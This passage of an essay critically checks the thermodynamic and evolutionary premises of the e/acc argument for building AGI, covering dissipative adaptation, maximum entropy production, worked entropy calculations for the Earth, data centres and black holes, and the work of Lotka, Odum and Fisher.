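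Guevara Erra and colleagues found that this entropy was close to its maximum when people were awake with their eyes open, and lower in deep sleep and in seizures that caused loss of awareness. More pairs were connected during those seizures, and the entropy fell because well over half of the possible pairs were connected. Closing the eyes while awake also lowered the entropy a great deal, sometimes to the level of the deepest sleep, so it does not track consciousness very closely.

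The threshold is also a problem. It was each person's average level of synchrony when awake with open eyes. An average often falls near the middle of the values, so roughly half the pairs are likely to exceed it in that state, and entropy is highest when half do. Guevara Erra and colleagues acknowledge that their choice already gives the waking state the maximum. They also tried a threshold based on scrambled versions of the signals, which was nearly the same and left the results unchanged, but it gives random noise the highest entropy. The recordings do show that synchrony in deep sleep and seizures differs from synchrony in alert people, but alertness has the highest entropy largely because of the method.

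For P1, it matters more that Guevara Erra and colleagues say they "do not deal with energy". They speculate about a link between information and energy but did not measure how much heat anyone's brain gave off.

The thermodynamic, path and brain-signal quantities are all called entropy because they share a formula, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The probabilities describe different things in each case. The formula also works for a pack of cards. A thoroughly shuffled pack has an entropy of ln 52!, or about 156, but it is no warmer than a sorted one.

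When Bender accused thoughtfuhk of confusing thermodynamic entropy with a count of futures, thoughtfuhk replied that the brain researchers had used Shannon entropy, the version from information theory, to cope with enormous numbers. That explains a step in their calculation but does not connect it to heat. A defender could try to show separately that creatures with more options or more varied brain activity also produce more thermodynamic entropy. That claim would need its own evidence, because people have used their intelligence to build power stations, which produce more entropy, but also to invent loft insulation and LED bulbs, which reduce energy use.

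### Dissipative adaptation

Unlike the work on path entropy, dissipative adaptation really does concern heat. It builds on a relation that the physicist G. E. Crooks published in 1999. Suppose someone films a small system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, and then runs the film backwards. Crooks worked out how the probabilities of the two films compare:

Pr(reverse path) / Pr(forward path) = exp(−ΔS)

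ΔS is the entropy, in units of k, that the forward path adds to the surroundings. It equals the heat released divided by the temperature. If a molecule releases enough heat for ΔS to be 3 when it changes shape, the exact reverse path is about a twentieth as likely.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* illustrates the relation with billiards. Without friction, a shot could run backwards as readily as forwards, but for a shot to reverse on a real table, the cloth would have to return heat to the balls at just the right moments. A ball that has lost 0.3 J to a table at room temperature has a ΔS of about 7 × 10¹⁹, so the chance of seeing its path in reverse is about e^(−7 × 10¹⁹).

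Crooks's relation compares a process with its own reverse. P1 requires a comparison between *different* outcomes from the same start, and Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, set out to provide one. They took a system that might end up in either of two states, which we can call A and B. They wrote down a version of Crooks's relation for each, averaged over the many microscopic paths that lead there, and divided one by the other. With some simplifying assumptions, the result is

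ln [Pr(A) / Pr(B)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. The four quantities are:

- Ω, the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the end state. More arrangements make an outcome more likely.
- R, the probability of going back from the end state to the start in the same time, with all motions and the outside drive reversed. Oddly, a higher R makes an outcome *more* likely, because a low barrier is easy to cross in both directions.
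- Ψ, the average heat released on the way to the end state, divided by the temperature. More heat makes an outcome more likely.
- Φ, a measure of how much that heat varies from one path to another. More variation makes an outcome less likely.

Only Ψ favours dissipation as such, and the other terms can outweigh it. Suppose the system releases more heat on its way to A than on its way to B, so that ΔΨ is 5, but the amount also varies more, so that ΔΦ is 4. Suppose also that A is the more orderly state, with Δ ln Ω equal to −2, and that the return probabilities are equal, so that their term is 0. The sum is −2 + 0 + 5 − 4 = −1, which makes A only about 37% as likely as B, despite the greater dissipation.

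Perunov and colleagues attach the phrase "all things being equal" to the separate tendencies, and they write that a path which maximises Ψ alone is not predicted to be likely. One reason is that a system can go through a futile cycle that ends where it began. Ψ and Φ then rise by the same amount and cancel out, so the system gives off heat without becoming any more likely to reach a different state.

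A playground swing illustrates their account of how dissipation *can* matter. Someone who pushes in time with the swing does much more work on it than someone who pushes at the wrong moments. Similarly, the parts of a driven system absorb more energy in some arrangements than in others. When the system happens to reach an arrangement in tune with the drive, the extra energy may carry it over a barrier. If it then gives off that energy as heat, it probably won't get back over.

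Perunov and colleagues worked this through for a particle between two equal barriers, with one state to its left and another to its right. An outside drive makes the left-hand barrier and the left-hand state rise and fall together, so returning from either side stays equally hard. If the barriers are ten times the typical thermal energy, the particle is about 150 times as likely to hop left as right at the best moment in the cycle, and about 27 times as likely on average. A hop to the left at the best moment releases heat, and a hop to the right releases none. Here, the outcome that dissipates more is also the more likely one. But Perunov and colleagues chose the set-up so that Ω and R would be equal on both sides, and one can't expect that of, say, two possible futures for a civilisation.

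The derivation also requires that the system be in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature and that something outside the system do work on it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives as examples a warm dish of bacteria that somebody shakes regularly and a puddle that lightning strikes occasionally. The Earth also qualifies, since it receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. The universe as a whole does not, because nobody knows of anything outside it that does work on it, so Jezos and bayeslord's "will of the universe" cannot be a consequence of this equation.

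The Earth doesn't provide much support for P1 either. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares a patch of ground with a tree to one without. The tree turns some of the sunlight into sugar and later burns the sugar, so the energy ends up as heat. Bare soil turns the same sunlight into heat directly. The totals may differ somewhat, since dark leaves absorb more light than pale sand, but the sunlight would be dissipated even without the tree, so the need to dissipate it doesn't explain why the tree is there. Mercury has no life, yet it takes in roughly as much solar energy as the Earth, because it is much smaller but also much closer to the Sun.

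A defender could replace P1 with a narrower claim that the physics supports: in a system with an outside drive, if two outcomes have equally many arrangements and are equally easy to reach, the one the system reaches by reliably releasing more heat is more likely. But deriving P3 from this claim would require estimating all four terms for a future with AGI and for one without it. Estimating Ω and R for a whole planet would take such detailed knowledge of its chemistry, living things and institutions that the equation would add little.

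### Systems that end up absorbing less

The word "states" in P1 obscures a further problem. Ψ is the heat that a system releases *on the way* to a state, which can be very different from the heat it goes on releasing once it is there.

*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022), a sympathetic introduction to England's work, describes a simulation of toy chemistry by Kachman, Owen and England. Absorbing a lot of work helped the simulated chemicals to change irreversibly, but they ended up less able to absorb work than before. Marsh calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" because its link to actual physical systems is unclear. He also reports an anonymous referee's objection that a path which absorbs work is more likely than its own reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a completely different path from the same start.

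Some very simple systems can end up either absorbing energy or avoiding it. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (Werlang, Matos and colleagues, 2022) calculates what happens when light of a single frequency shines on something like an atom with three energy levels. In one version, the light lifts the atom from a low level to a high one, and from there it can drop back either to where it started or to a third level that the light does not affect. Eventually it drops to the third level and stays there, so after an initial burst it absorbs almost nothing.

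In the other version, the light lifts the atom from its lowest level and the atom keeps falling back to where the light can lift it again, so it absorbs and gives off energy for as long as the light is on. Werlang and colleagues also found that a single four-level system could settle into either behaviour, depending on which pair of levels the light connected. They compare the behaviour in the first version to the way photosynthetic pigments avoid absorbing harmful ultraviolet light. Neither outcome is more natural than the other, so there is no general answer to whether driven matter favours states that dissipate more.

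### The maximum entropy production hypothesis

P1 would follow almost immediately from the *maximum entropy production principle*, the hypothesis that a system with several possible states settles into the one that produces entropy fastest. But the principle is false as a rule for every physical system. For example, when 4 amps flow through a 1-ohm resistor and a 3-ohm resistor in parallel, the current splits in the way that produces the least heat. The 1-ohm resistor carries 3 amps and the 3-ohm resistor carries 1 amp, and together they give off 12 watts. An even split would give off 16 watts, and sending all the current through the 3-ohm resistor would give off 48.

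Sawada and Toma (2026), in *External Entropy Production and Human Evolution toward Multi-body Life*, limit the principle to systems far from equilibrium and use it to explain why people have technology. They distinguish the entropy people produce inside their bodies from the entropy they produce outside, with fires, vehicles and factories, and put external production at more than two thousand times internal production. With ordinary figures for energy use, the ratio is closer to 25, since the world uses roughly 2,400 watts per person and a resting body gives off about 100. External production is still much larger, and Sawada and Toma conclude that entropy production is "the goal of nature" far from equilibrium and that technology is only the means.

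To support the principle, they cite experiments on convection and on growth patterns in materials, along with England's work on self-replication. Their theoretical argument is that the probability of producing entropy σ, divided by the probability of producing −σ, grows exponentially with σ. They take this to be equivalent to the principle when there are several possible outcomes. But like Crooks's relation, this ratio compares an outcome only with its opposite.

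In a made-up example, a process produces +1 unit of entropy 70% of the time, −1 unit 26% of the time, +3 units 4% of the time and −3 units 0.2% of the time. It is about e times as likely to produce +1 unit as −1, and about e³ times as likely to produce +3 units as −3, as the relation requires. Yet it is much more likely to produce 1 unit than 3.

*Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) derives a minimum amount of heat that anything must release when it copies itself. The minimum is higher if it copies itself faster or if the copies are more durable. The bacterium *E. coli*, when dividing every 20 minutes, releases less than three times this minimum. England presents this as a sign of how efficiently the bacterium turns food into a new cell. Heat output so close to the minimum would be hard to explain if bacteria were under pressure to produce as much entropy as possible.

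England makes a similar comparison between RNA and DNA. A simple copying reaction releases about 10 kilocalories of heat per mole. RNA that doubles every hour needs to release at least 7, so the reaction can drive its copying. DNA is more durable and would need to release at least 16, so the same reaction could not copy it at that speed. In this case, the molecule that needed to release less heat had the advantage. England finds this intriguing because other researchers had argued on different grounds that RNA came before DNA.

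Sawada and Toma's model of human evolution does not test the principle either. In its two equations, brain size grows with group size and group size grows with brain size. The model then makes entropy production proportional to group size. Entropy production does not affect the first two equations, so anything else that increases with group size, such as the amount of gossip, would fit just as well. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the fossils. Sawada and Toma solve the equations only for the start of the process, but if one continues with the same values, brain size becomes infinite after about 200,000 years. In their own table, brains took around 2.5 million years to grow from about 460 to 1,565 cubic centimetres.

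Sawada and Toma also grant that living things have sometimes survived hard conditions by reducing their entropy production. Their example is a slime mould whose cells live separately in good conditions but gather when conditions worsen. The gathered cells form a stalk, and some become spores that stay dormant until conditions improve. Sawada and Toma say the conditions for their principle do not hold in such cases. A simpler explanation is that slime moulds that formed spores left more descendants than those that did not, regardless of how much entropy they produced.

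Sawada and Toma do not advise anyone to produce more entropy. They hope that understanding the process will help people counter global warming, so they apparently see no problem with resisting what they call nature's goal.

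## Calculating what an entropy standard would recommend

Suppose P1 were true and someone adopted entropy production as her goal. She could then rank actions by how much entropy they produce. If the argument from nature to AGI is right, making AGI should rank at or near the top. The calculations needed to check this are mostly division.

### The Earth's entropy production

The Earth produces entropy mainly by turning sunlight into heat. Gibbins and Haigh (2020), in *Entropy production rates of the climate*, give the rule for heat that flows at a rate F from a hotter place to a colder one:

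entropy production = F × (1/T_cold − 1/T_hot)

Here, T_hot is the temperature of the Sun's surface, 5,772 K, and T_cold is about 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates into space. *Order out of Randomness* (2017) gives both temperatures, along with the strength of the sunlight and the share that the Earth reflects. The calculation has five steps:

1. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun, so the average is about 340 watts per square metre.
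2. The Earth reflects 29% of this and absorbs the remaining 240 watts or so.
3. The surface area is about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the Earth absorbs about 1.22 × 10¹⁷ watts in total.
4. Dividing by 255 K gives the entropy that leaves with the Earth's heat, about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ watts per kelvin (W/K). Dividing by 5,772 K gives the entropy that arrives with the sunlight, about 0.2 × 10¹⁴ W/K.
5. The Earth produces the difference, about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ W/K.

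Radiation leaving a warm body carries a third more entropy than the rule gives, because emitting light into empty space is itself irreversible. With this correction, and another for scattered sunlight, Gibbins and Haigh's model climates produce about 1.3 W/K per square metre, compared with the 0.9 calculated here. The first correction applies equally to heat from engines and computers, so humanity's share hardly changes.

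The *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (Energy Institute, 2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ J), an average of about 19 terawatts (1.9 × 10¹³ W). If all of it ends up as heat that leaves the Earth at 255 K, it produces about 7.5 × 10¹⁰ W/K of entropy, or 0.016% of the Earth's total. Fossil fuels, which supplied 86% of the energy, account for 0.014% by themselves. Human energy use therefore adds roughly 0.015% to the entropy the planet would produce without us.

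Data centres add far less. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that they used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. This produces entropy at 2.2 × 10⁸ W/K, about half a millionth of the Earth's total. If all the electricity came from power stations that are 40% efficient, counting the heat lost in generating it could raise this to a little over a millionth. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which would roughly double these figures.

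Someone who wanted the Earth to produce more entropy would do better to cover pale desert with black plastic sheeting. If the sheeting absorbed an extra 80 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, about 700 square kilometres of it (roughly the area of Singapore) would match all the world's data centres. An area the size of the United Kingdom would match humanity's energy use.

### Computers, heaters and sunlight

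A 1-kilowatt server and a 1-kilowatt electric heater in the same room produce entropy at the same rate, whether the server is proving theorems or running an endless loop. Intelligence therefore adds no value under an entropy standard.

Good engineering even counts against a computer. Zhu and Zhu cite Landauer's principle, which sets the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information:

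E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J of heat, and actual computers release many times more. Bringing them closer to this limit would lower the entropy produced by each calculation. The IEA finds that the energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen by a factor of at least ten each year. Someone who wants more entropy should welcome this only if it leads people to run more than ten times as many tasks.

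If entropy production were the goal, the energy that AI saves elsewhere would also count against it, although Zhu and Zhu treat such savings as a benefit. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, nearly four times what it expects all data centres to use in 2030. It also estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%, so the overall effect on energy use is uncertain.

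A solar-powered computer adds almost nothing to entropy production, for the same reason that a tree adds little to what bare soil produces. *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics* (2009) explains that sunlight produces entropy when something on Earth absorbs it. Suppose a solar panel absorbs 200 watts and sends 40 of them to a computer. The panel gives off 160 watts as heat and the computer gives off the other 40. Dark ground in the same place would absorb the same 200 watts and give them all off as heat. By the rule above, either arrangement produces about 0.75 W/K once the heat has left the Earth.

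A panel on pale sand or snow does add entropy, but only because of its colour, and she could get that without the computer.

### One kilogram of matter

Burning a kilogram of petrol releases about 46 million joules. If the heat spreads into surroundings at 288 K, their entropy rises by 46,000,000/288, or about 1.6 × 10⁵ J/K. On a larger scale, the best use of matter under an entropy standard is to throw it into a black hole, which produces more entropy than burning it.

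Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, give the formula for the entropy of a black hole that does not rotate:

S = 4πkGM² / (cħ)

M is the black hole's mass, G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant from quantum theory. The entropy depends on the *square* of the mass, so a kilogram adds more to a large black hole than to a small one. Adding a small mass m changes M² to M² + 2Mm + m². The last term is too small to matter, so the increase is

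ΔS = 8πkGMm / (cħ)

The constants multiply to about 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ J/K per kilogram squared. *Sagittarius A* (2025) puts the black hole at the centre of our galaxy at 4.1 million times the mass of the Sun, or about 8.2 × 10³⁶ kilograms. Dropping one kilogram into the black hole therefore adds about 6 × 10³⁰ J/K to its entropy. *Extreme Astrophysics with GRAVITY* (2024) gives a slightly larger mass, 4.297 million Suns, which would raise the increase to 6.3 × 10³⁰ J/K.

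This is nearly 4 × 10²⁵ times what burning the petrol yields, and as much as the Earth produces in about 400 million years at its present rate. Any matter will do, including gravel or computer chips. Larger black holes yield more per kilogram. *Biocosmology* (2022) mentions the one in the galaxy M87, which has about 6 billion times the Sun's mass and would yield about 1,500 times as much.

Black holes also produce more entropy than living things can. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares feeding nutrients to *E. coli* with throwing the same nutrients into a black hole. For any realistic black hole left by a dead star, no number of bacterial generations could produce as much entropy. The essay calls maximum entropy a "terrible proxy metric" for judging futures, because the best way to increase entropy is usually to throw things into a black hole.

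Egan and Lineweaver's estimates for the observable universe rank its contents as follows, in units of the constant k:

| Component | Entropy (k) |
|---|---|
| Supermassive black holes | 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Black holes from dead stars | 5.9 × 10⁹⁷ |
| Light and other radiation | 5.4 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Neutrinos left over from the early universe | 5.2 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Dark matter | 2 × 10⁸⁸ |
| Gravitons left over from the early universe | 6.2 × 10⁸⁷ |
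| Gas and dust between stars and galaxies | 7.1 × 10⁸¹ |
| Stars | 9.5 × 10⁸⁰ |

Some of these figures are very uncertain. The one for dark matter could be wrong by a factor of ten, and Egan and Lineweaver leave out some kinds of black hole that might not exist. One of these kinds could hold more entropy than the supermassive ones. But no plausible correction would bring planets, let alone anything living on them, near the top of the ranking.

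### Rate, total and local production

The figures so far for the Earth are rates of entropy production, while those for the kilogram are totals. Someone who wants the highest *rate* today should burn her petrol now, but if she wants the highest *total* in the long run, she should save it for launching matter towards a black hole. At 17 kilometres a second, roughly the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, a kilogram would take about 480 million years to cover the 27,000 light years to the centre of the Galaxy. Until it arrived, burning the petrol would have produced more entropy.

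*Replacing Anthropy with entropy* (2008) finds that, on the scale of the universe, matter falling into black holes produces entropy faster than any other known source. Even at that scale, she would have to decide what to include in the total. Egan and Lineweaver describe two ways of counting. One follows a region that expands with the universe. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) puts the upper limit on such a region's entropy at around 10¹²³ k, which leaves a great deal of room for increase. The other counts everything inside the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which events happening now can never affect us, and adds an entropy for the horizon itself. The horizon's entropy is about 2.6 × 10¹²² k, while everything inside has only 1.2 × 10¹⁰³ k. The horizon is already almost as large as it will ever be, so hardly anything she did would noticeably change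 this total.

The rate has the same problem. Gibbins and Haigh distinguish the entropy produced by the whole planet from the entropy produced by processes in matter alone, such as rain, wind and evaporation. Those processes produce only 0.027–0.048 W/K per square metre. As a share of this smaller total, humanity's contribution rises to 0.3–0.5%, and that of data centres to about one part in 100,000. In Gibbins and Haigh's model, a stronger greenhouse effect raises the rate for matter but does not directly affect the rate for the planet. So she should welcome more carbon dioxide if she counts only matter, but care more about darkening the surface than about the gas if she counts the whole planet.

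A third possibility is *local* production, the entropy that one thing produces. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who writes as Beff Jezos, seems to mean this in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, where he says that people produce heat far more efficiently than a rock of similar mass. That depends on the rock. A 70-kilogram slab of dark stone, 3 centimetres thick, has an area of nearly 0.9 square metres. In a sunny place it could absorb and give off about 150 watts on average, compared with a resting body's 100. Verdon also counts the electricity people use, which puts them well ahead of the slab. Much of the slab's heat doesn't add to the planet's total, since the ground underneath would otherwise have absorbed most of the same light.

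Whether the solar-powered computer is worth building depends on which quantity she measures. Covering dark ground with solar panels and computers is a great success if she measures local entropy production, because the computers' 40 watts count in full. It achieves nothing if she measures the planet's rate. If she measures the long-run total for the universe, it wastes material that could have gone into a black hole. P1 does not settle which of these she should maximise, so she would have to choose for some other reason.

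### What follows for AGI

AGI could still be defended as the best *means* of producing entropy, since it might send a lot of matter to the centre of the Galaxy, which people are unlikely to do. The calculation doesn't rule this out, so P3 might be true. But AGI would then be valuable only as a tool, and only until it had done its work. A one-tonne rack of servers that draws 100 kilowatts for ten years produces about 10¹¹ J/K of entropy, while dropping the rack into the black hole would add 6 × 10³³ J/K. People, libraries and anything else with mass would also produce far more entropy if dropped in.

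The calculation shows that entropy production does not single out AGI as the thing to build. It does not refute P5a, because someone could accept that feeding black holes is the best thing anyone can do. Few people would accept this, which suggests that those who find the argument attractive value something other than entropy production. The calculation also does not count against other reasons for building AGI.

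### The reply from usable energy

Verdon has since described a different goal, maximising free energy *capture*. In an interview on the podcast Manifold, he calls this "a much better metric for the progress of civilization" and says that it can be derived from the equations of physics. He would also consider how sophisticated a life form is, how much energy it uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts. Black plastic and a black hole that swallows a planet would presumably both score badly on this measure.

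This goal differs from producing entropy, as we can see from the Kardashev scale. A civilisation reaches the first level when it uses as much power as the Earth receives from sunlight, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or roughly 9,000 times what humanity uses now. If it did this by capturing that sunlight, the Earth's entropy production would rise by only about 30%. The planet already absorbs most of the light, and it would get warmer if it absorbed the rest, so each watt it radiated would carry away less entropy.

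The reply therefore avoids recommending a black hole by changing the standard. We can use physics to calculate how much free energy a city captures, but not to show that capturing it is better than letting it fall on bare rock. A hurricane also draws on free energy to keep itself going, so Verdon needs words like "sophisticated" and "progress" to exclude such cases, and those words express a judgement about what is worth having. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* tentatively suggests a similar measure, a "thermodynamic GDP" that would count the number and complexity of the steps that extract useful work from a flow of energy, but for the more modest purpose of describing living systems.

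Verdon's criteria can also conflict. Suppose one civilisation uses 20 terawatts for 1,000 years and another uses 1 terawatt for 10,000 years. The first captures twice as much energy in total, but the second lasts ten times as long. No equation in thermodynamics determines which did better. Verdon recommends maximising energy capture, which would favour the first, but then says he is trying to maximise how long civilisation holds together, which would favour the second.

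Others who start from free energy have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) traces "thermoethics" back to the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who in 1912 urged people not to waste free energy and to make the best use of it. In one version, all living beings should *minimise* the total entropy of the universe. On this view, burning libraries and killing are wrong because they destroy organisation. Ostwald and Verdon could agree on every measurement of heat and work and still disagree about whether to burn a barrel of oil today or save it.

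## Checking the evolutionary premises

Evolution might push living things towards greater energy use even if physics in general does not. A defender could then keep P2 (evolution serves this trend by producing intelligence) and P3 (AGI would serve it better) without relying on P1. Irwin (2026) takes a similar view in *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, arguing that natural selection favours organisms that use energy more effectively, and that this degrades more energy and raises total entropy.

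### What natural selection optimises

Irwin still accepts that the criterion of fitness must be reproductive success. Selection therefore increases intelligence, complexity or energy use only where having more of it leads to more offspring. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its resting energy, so a slightly bigger brain has to bring enough extra food, mates or safety to make up for the energy it uses. Tapeworms lost the guts their ancestors had because they live in a host's intestine and absorb food the host has already digested.

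Selection does not maximise what would be best for a whole population either. If all the trees in a forest stayed at knee height, they would catch nearly the same sunlight without using energy to grow trunks. But a tree that grew slightly taller than its neighbours would shade them and leave more seeds, so trunks evolve to be taller until the extra wood takes more energy than the extra light provides. Much of the world's wood exists only because trees compete with each other. *The Woody Planet* estimates that stems and trunks hold about 315 billion tonnes of carbon, more than half of all the carbon in living things.

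Species form a branching tree, but ProgrammingGodJordan assumes a ladder when calling AGI the next step. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived some six or seven million years ago, and both have changed since, so chimpanzees are not an earlier stage of humans. The bacteria in a person's gut have as long an ancestry as the person, with far more generations. Anyone can trace one species back through the tree and call the forks along the way "steps", but the same method would make any other living species, such as the dandelion, the goal of evolution.

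In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord argue that if every species in our ancestry had been afraid of "evolutionary forks from itself", our intelligence and civilisation would never have emerged. That may be true, but being necessary for our existence does not make something worth repeating. Someone whose grandparents met in a refugee camp would not exist without the war that displaced them, but that gives her no reason to start another war.

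### Trends away from a lower limit

The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago, and a defender of P2 can reasonably ask why, if nothing pushes life towards complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould answered in *Full House* (1996) with the example of a drunkard who staggers at random between the wall of a bar and the gutter. He can't go through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter, even though each step is as likely to take him towards the wall as away from it. Similarly, life began near the lowest complexity possible for a living thing, so its descendants could become much more complex but not much simpler.

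Suppose that 1,024 lineages start at level 1, the minimum. In each round, half the lineages at every level go up by one and the other half go down by one, except that a lineage at level 1 stays there instead of going down. After four rounds, they are spread out as follows:

| Level of complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lineages | 384 | 256 | 256 | 64 | 64 |

The average has risen from 1 to about 2.2 and the maximum from 1 to 5, but level 1 is still the most common. Biologists call this a *passive* trend. In a *driven* trend, increases are more likely than decreases even for lineages far from the limit.

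The biologist Daniel McShea (1994), in *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, described three tests for telling them apart:

- **The minimum.** If something drives all lineages upwards, the simplest ones should become more complex too. If the trend is passive, the minimum should stay roughly where it was.
- **Ancestors and descendants.** Away from the limit, a driven trend should produce more increases than decreases. In the example, equal numbers go up and down from level 3.
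- **Subgroups.** A passive trend gives the whole population a long tail of complex lineages, because the limit blocks the other side. A subgroup that lives far from the limit should spread out evenly in both directions. If it has the same lopsided shape as the whole, something is probably driving it.

McShea earlier compared the backbones of ancestral and descendant mammals and found no general tendency for them to become more complex. For life as a whole, the minimum level of complexity has hardly risen, since bacteria still exist. Irwin reports that complexity stayed basically static for two billion years, then rose sharply between about a billion and 500 million years ago. He adds that no single group has to become more complex, and he partly explains the overall increase as Gould did, arguing that if life started as simple as possible, some later forms had to be more complex.

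None of this rules out driven trends in particular groups. Apes, dolphins and crows evolved large brains separately, which suggests that selection often favors intelligence in animals with certain ways of life. But this supports only the weaker version of P2, that intelligence has sometimes evolved.

Bacteria also remain a major form of life. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants contain about 450 billion tonnes, bacteria 70 billion, and animals 2 billion, including 0.06 billion in humans. Bacteria therefore contain more than a thousand times as much carbon as humans.

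Other measures give a different order. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* multiplies each group's mass by the distance it travels in a year. Humans score around 4,000 gigatonne-kilometres, and bacteria and similar microbes score much less than 50. Irwin prefers energy used per gram, which rises from simple cells to complex ones and again in multicellular organisms. But a shrew uses at least ten times as much energy per gram as a person, so this measure doesn't put the most intelligent animal first either. People who rank species by intelligence will find humans at the top, but they chose that standard themselves.

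### Lotka's proposal about energy flow

The best case for an evolutionary trend in energy use dates from 1922, when the American scientist Alfred Lotka, in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Organisms compete for available energy, and selection favours those that capture it and direct it towards preserving their own species.
2. At first, this only diverts energy from the losers to the winners.
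3. If there is energy that no organism is yet using, one that can tap it will spread, and the total flow of energy through living things will rise.
4. The total can also rise without more living matter, if matter goes round the cycle of life faster. For example, if farmers grew two crops a year instead of one, each in half the time, the same fields could feed twice as many people with no more standing in them at any moment.
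5. Natural selection therefore tends to make the total flow as large as the constraints on the system allow.

The conclusion depends on the condition in the third step. Suppose a valley supplies 60,000 kilocalories of food a day, all of which the animals there already eat. One species needs 1,000 a day per animal and a thriftier one needs 600, so the valley can support either 60 of the first or 100 of the second. If selection replaces the first species with the second, the total energy flow is still 60,000 kilocalories a day. Lotka acknowledged that using energy economically is an advantage when energy is limited. Van Valen, in *Evolution as a zero-sum game for energy*, treats this as the normal situation, in which one species can gain energy only if another loses it.

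Lotka also separated selection from evolution. Selection can only act on variants that arise, and he wrote that it was "not lawful to infer immediately" that evolution maximises the energy flow. He thought it only probable that suitable variants would turn up sooner or later. He also left open what "compatible with the constraints" means, which makes the principle hard to test. If a biologist finds an ecosystem with a low energy flow, a supporter can always say that some constraint kept it low.

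Hall and McWhirter's *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (2023) is sympathetic to the principle but reports this difficulty. As evidence for the principle, it describes a survey of a Puerto Rican forest in which net photosynthesis, the energy left after the plants' own respiration, peaked at middle elevations. The researchers had predicted this because heat increases respiration lower down and clouds block sunlight higher up. But heat and clouds would have these effects whether or not selection maximised anything, so the peak is weak evidence for the principle.

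Even if Lotka was right, his principle is about the energy that organisms use, whereas P1 is about entropy. A forest fire dissipates in an afternoon the energy that trees stored over decades, but no tree benefits when its wood burns faster. Hall and McWhirter therefore hold that selection favours high entropy production "only incidentally". *What did Lotka really say?* concludes that restating his principle as maximum entropy production requires rather stringent extra conditions.

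The principle does not single out intelligence either. Plants and algae store solar energy in their tissues at a rate of more than 100 terawatts, at least five times what humanity uses. Lotka did think that people had sped up the circulation of matter through living things, and in doing so had probably been "unconsciously fulfilling a law of nature", but he did not infer that they should speed it up further.

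### Odum's energy ethics

The ecologist Howard Odum did draw advice from Lotka's idea. He and the physicist Richard Pinkerton first refined it in 1955 by asking how fast a process should run to deliver the most *useful* power. In their example, a falling weight lifts a load over a pulley. Suppose the falling weight is 10 units and the speed is proportional to the difference between the weight and the load. The useful power is then proportional to the load times the speed:

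- With a load of 2, it is 2 × 8 = 16.
- With a load of 5, it is 5 × 5 = 25.
- With a load of 8, it is 8 × 2 = 16.

The best load is half the weight, so half the energy does useful work and the rest becomes heat. Odum generalised this to the *maximum power principle*, according to which the systems that last are those that deliver the most useful power. The 50% figure depends on the assumption about speed. In a frictionless pulley that starts from rest, the best load is about 62% of the weight.

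In *The Ecosystem, Energy, and Human Values* (1977), Odum derived duties from the principle. While energy supplies are growing, "one must grow if one can" to maximise the system's power, but once they level off, people should give up on growth and serve the biosphere. Odum expected a decline, so he recommended small towns, fewer children and new homesteads on church land. According to Hall and McWhirter, in the 1960s, when fossil fuels were abundant, he had thought the United States should stay in the race to use them.

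Odum's advice changed because the energy supply changed, and it is consistent if the goal was always to maximise useful power over time. But Lotka's argument does not supply that goal. Odum writes that humanity must serve the biosphere to survive, a practical reason that will persuade people who want humanity to survive. In his last book, which neoscenes' *back to thermo, social systems, creativity, and, uh, what else?* quotes, he puts it more strongly: "System survival makes right". This is a bridge premise, but it is hard to accept without exceptions, since a slave society can survive.

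### Fisher's theorem and the case for variety

Jezos and bayeslord rely on a different piece of evolutionary theory, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection* is that the rate at which selection raises a population's average fitness, at a given moment, equals its additive genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely individuals differ, as the average of the squared distances from the mean. The *additive* part is the part that comes from the separate effects of genes, which offspring reliably inherit. For a population with separate generations, one divides by the average fitness:

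increase in average fitness = additive variance in fitness / average fitness

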